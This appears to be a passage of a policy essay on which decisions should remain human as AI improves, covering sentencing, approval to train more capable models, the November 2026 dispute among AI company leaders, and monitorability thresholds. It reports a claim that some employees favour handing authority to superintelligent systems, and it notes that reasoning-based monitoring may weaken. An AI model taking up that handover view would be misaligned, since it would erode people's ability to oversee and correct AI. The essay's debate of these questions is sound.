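A judge should still choose prison sentences herself and give her own reasons. Prison seriously harms someone who can't refuse it, so the state owes him a hearing from a person who could decide otherwise and has to defend her decision on appeal. The EU's AI Act takes a similar position. It classifies systems that help judges apply the law as high-risk, and its preamble states that the final decision must remain a human one.

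This conclusion is less secure than the one about drugs, because it rests on a disputed view of what a defendant deserves. A legislature could democratically choose to automate sentencing, as many have with speeding fines, and excellent AI judgement would make that choice more reasonable. The legislature should still decide what punishment is for and keep the power to change its mind.

### Training a more capable AI

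All four reasons apply to the decision to train a more capable AI system. Nobody can confirm that today's systems would judge a successor's safety well, and companies make this decision too rarely for audits to show whether they would. The consequences could reach people who have nothing to do with the company. Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't help if somebody had already stolen a copy. People should therefore make this decision, with AI systems as advisers at most.

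It also matters which people make the decision. If a chief executive authorises the training, a person is in charge, but almost nobody affected has any say. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such a technology at all. Lovely's confidence that no public would vote for it is a guess, but his point about the process doesn't depend on it. Amodei has said he is "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people are making these decisions (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*).

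The companies have proposed outside checks. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an international authority that could inspect and audit the most capable systems. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that developers shouldn't train a system without a strong case that it would remain under human control. Two months later Amodei called for a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* adds that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment.

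That delay was Anthropic's own choice. Developers should need approval from an independent public authority before training AI systems above some level of capability. If AI judgement became demonstrably excellent, the authority could rely on it to assess safety, but people would still have to decide how capable they want AI systems to be.

### The dispute of November 2026

In autumn 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to argue publicly about how much control to give AI. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a common but mostly unspoken assumption that AI will end human primacy. The lecture appeared as OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, although the views were Ball's own. In early November, Altman wrote that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November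 that "we should not be okay with a ‘handover’ of society to AI", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

Three days later, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. They said some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. It is unclear from the article how many employees hold this view. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often publicly advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

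Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as writing that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He opposes letting AI govern people, but thinks letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is clearly desirable in many cases. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he also argued that governments, companies, individuals and society should share decisions about AI autonomy.

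Some of Amodei's earlier remarks fit this distinction. In a February interview with The New York Times, he said people would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. This could just mean automating tasks such as driving. Mills also quotes him as saying that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

An essay Amodei wrote in 2024 is harder to reconcile with his reply. It describes an economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. Deciding who gets what is a large part of government. Amodei presented this economy as one possibility, but The Straits Times notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks in his November post.

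The distinction between tasks and uses of power over people is sound, but some decisions are both, such as choosing which patient gets a donated kidney. A hospital could let a system match kidneys to patients by published rules, but people should write the rules.

*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) also reports Amodei's complaint that rivals engage in "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He accused them of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products. But CIOL reports that he didn't consider Anthropic's own approach to automating tasks fundamentally different from theirs. All three men reject handing over government, and their companies are all building systems that do more without people. The companies also have commercial interests, and Anthropic had listed its shares the week before.

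On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more concrete proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. The test at the first threshold would focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Researchers can now monitor models by reading the reasoning they write out. Brockman has warned that this may work less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

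Altman and Brockman would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. For N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token))

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. It is hard to see how this could set a limit relative to people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predict the next token better than people do. Perplexity also measures a checkable skill, and may reveal little about a model's judgement.

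Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't say how society would decide. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't specify where the first limit would be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. OpenAI's 2023 proposal had at least included an inspecting authority. Altman accepted that "the details will matter a lot" in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

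### Whether people have to understand

The computer scientist Amit Sahai thinks people also need to understand what they approve. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Sahai (2026) imagines an AI system that designs a fusion power plant on principles no person had thought of. The plant would produce one terawatt, about as much power as a thousand large nuclear reactors. Before anyone built it, he would want communities of people to understand why the design works and why they should believe it is safe.

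Sahai argues that a mathematical guarantee applies only to a model of the plant, so somebody has to examine the evidence that the real plant will behave like the model. He would therefore train many more mathematicians, whom society could call on to study important AI discoveries. He doesn't want people to repeat work that AI does more reliably, and he accepts that human involvement doesn't automatically improve a technical decision.

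A critic could reply that this expresses a value but doesn't show that human understanding is necessary. If AI systems were demonstrably better at examining the evidence too, people's understanding of the plant would not make it safer. Sahai calls this "a serious position" but objects that it would leave enormous decisions resting "on reasons that no human community understands". That objection matters only to someone who already values understanding or control. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, is more explicit about the value he relies on. He argues that people must steer in every field, starting from the axiom that people should help humanity flourish, and admits that not everyone accepts it. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* criticizes Ball for defending human primacy without convincingly explaining what makes it valuable.

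The reply refutes the claim that people will always need to understand a design to make it safe. But understanding is currently one of the few ways to check whether an AI system's judgement is good, so Sahai's mathematicians would be useful even to someone who didn't share his values.

It is also reasonable to want some people to understand how a power station works. Most citizens don't understand today's power stations and rely on engineers who do. Those engineers can disagree in public, and a citizen who distrusts one can ask another. If nobody understood a power station, citizens could still vote on it, but they would depend on AI systems for information about the alternatives.

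### Objections to keeping people involved

Human judgement is biased too, and sometimes worse than a simple algorithm's. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated that using an algorithm could have cut the number of New York defendants jailed before trial by up to 42 per cent without increasing missed court dates. Where the evidence is this good, we shouldn't keep a person in charge on the grounds that people judge better. But people have a right to govern themselves even when their judgement is biased. We let people who reason badly vote, although we limit what a majority can do to a minority.

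Delay can also cost lives. Suppose a new drug would save 1,200 lives a year and human review takes a month. The review costs 100 lives, so it is worthwhile only if

(chance of catching a fatal mistake) × (lives the mistake would cost) > 100

If the chance is 1 per cent, the mistake would have to cause more than 10,000 deaths. As AI systems make fewer mistakes, this becomes a strong argument against having people approve each action, but only a weak one against letting them set the threshold, because they can do that before the drug arrives.

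Delaying a more capable AI system might also lead to deaths, if the system would have found new cures. Altman has said that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" is "a terrible sales pitch". But a six-month delay to test a model is a much less dramatic choice, and the harm it might cause should be estimated properly. The case for accepting such a delay is that a mistake could do far more harm than a bad drug and be impossible to reverse.

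Companies that keep people involved in decisions may lose out to competitors that don't. Ball's lecture describes a company whose AI systems do almost everything better than people. If its managers only slow it down, they have a strong incentive to let the AI systems decide, and across a whole economy people could lose control without deciding to give it up. *AI as Normal Technology* is more hopeful, predicting that people and organisations will keep control and that more and more of people's work will be controlling AI. This seems plausible where customers or insurers pay for reliability, but less so where a company's mistakes mostly harm other people.

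A law that requires every company to keep people involved in a decision stops companies from gaining an advantage over domestic rivals by leaving people out. Laws against child labour work the same way. But a country that keeps people involved can still be at a disadvantage to countries that don't, and this is most serious in war. Amodei has said that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he also worries about too few "fingers on the button", because a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Human involvement is no less important when countries compete, but to preserve it, governments would need an agreement and a way to check that the others were keeping it.

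The last objection is that a nominal overseer prevents nothing and takes the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly at fault, but Uber had asked her to watch a machine that almost never needed intervention, a task people do badly.

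A human overseer is a real check only if she has enough time and information to judge and can refuse without losing her job. A company can test this by occasionally giving her a decision it knows is bad. If she approves most of these, the company should give her better conditions or remove her from the process, and its directors should be accountable for what the system does.
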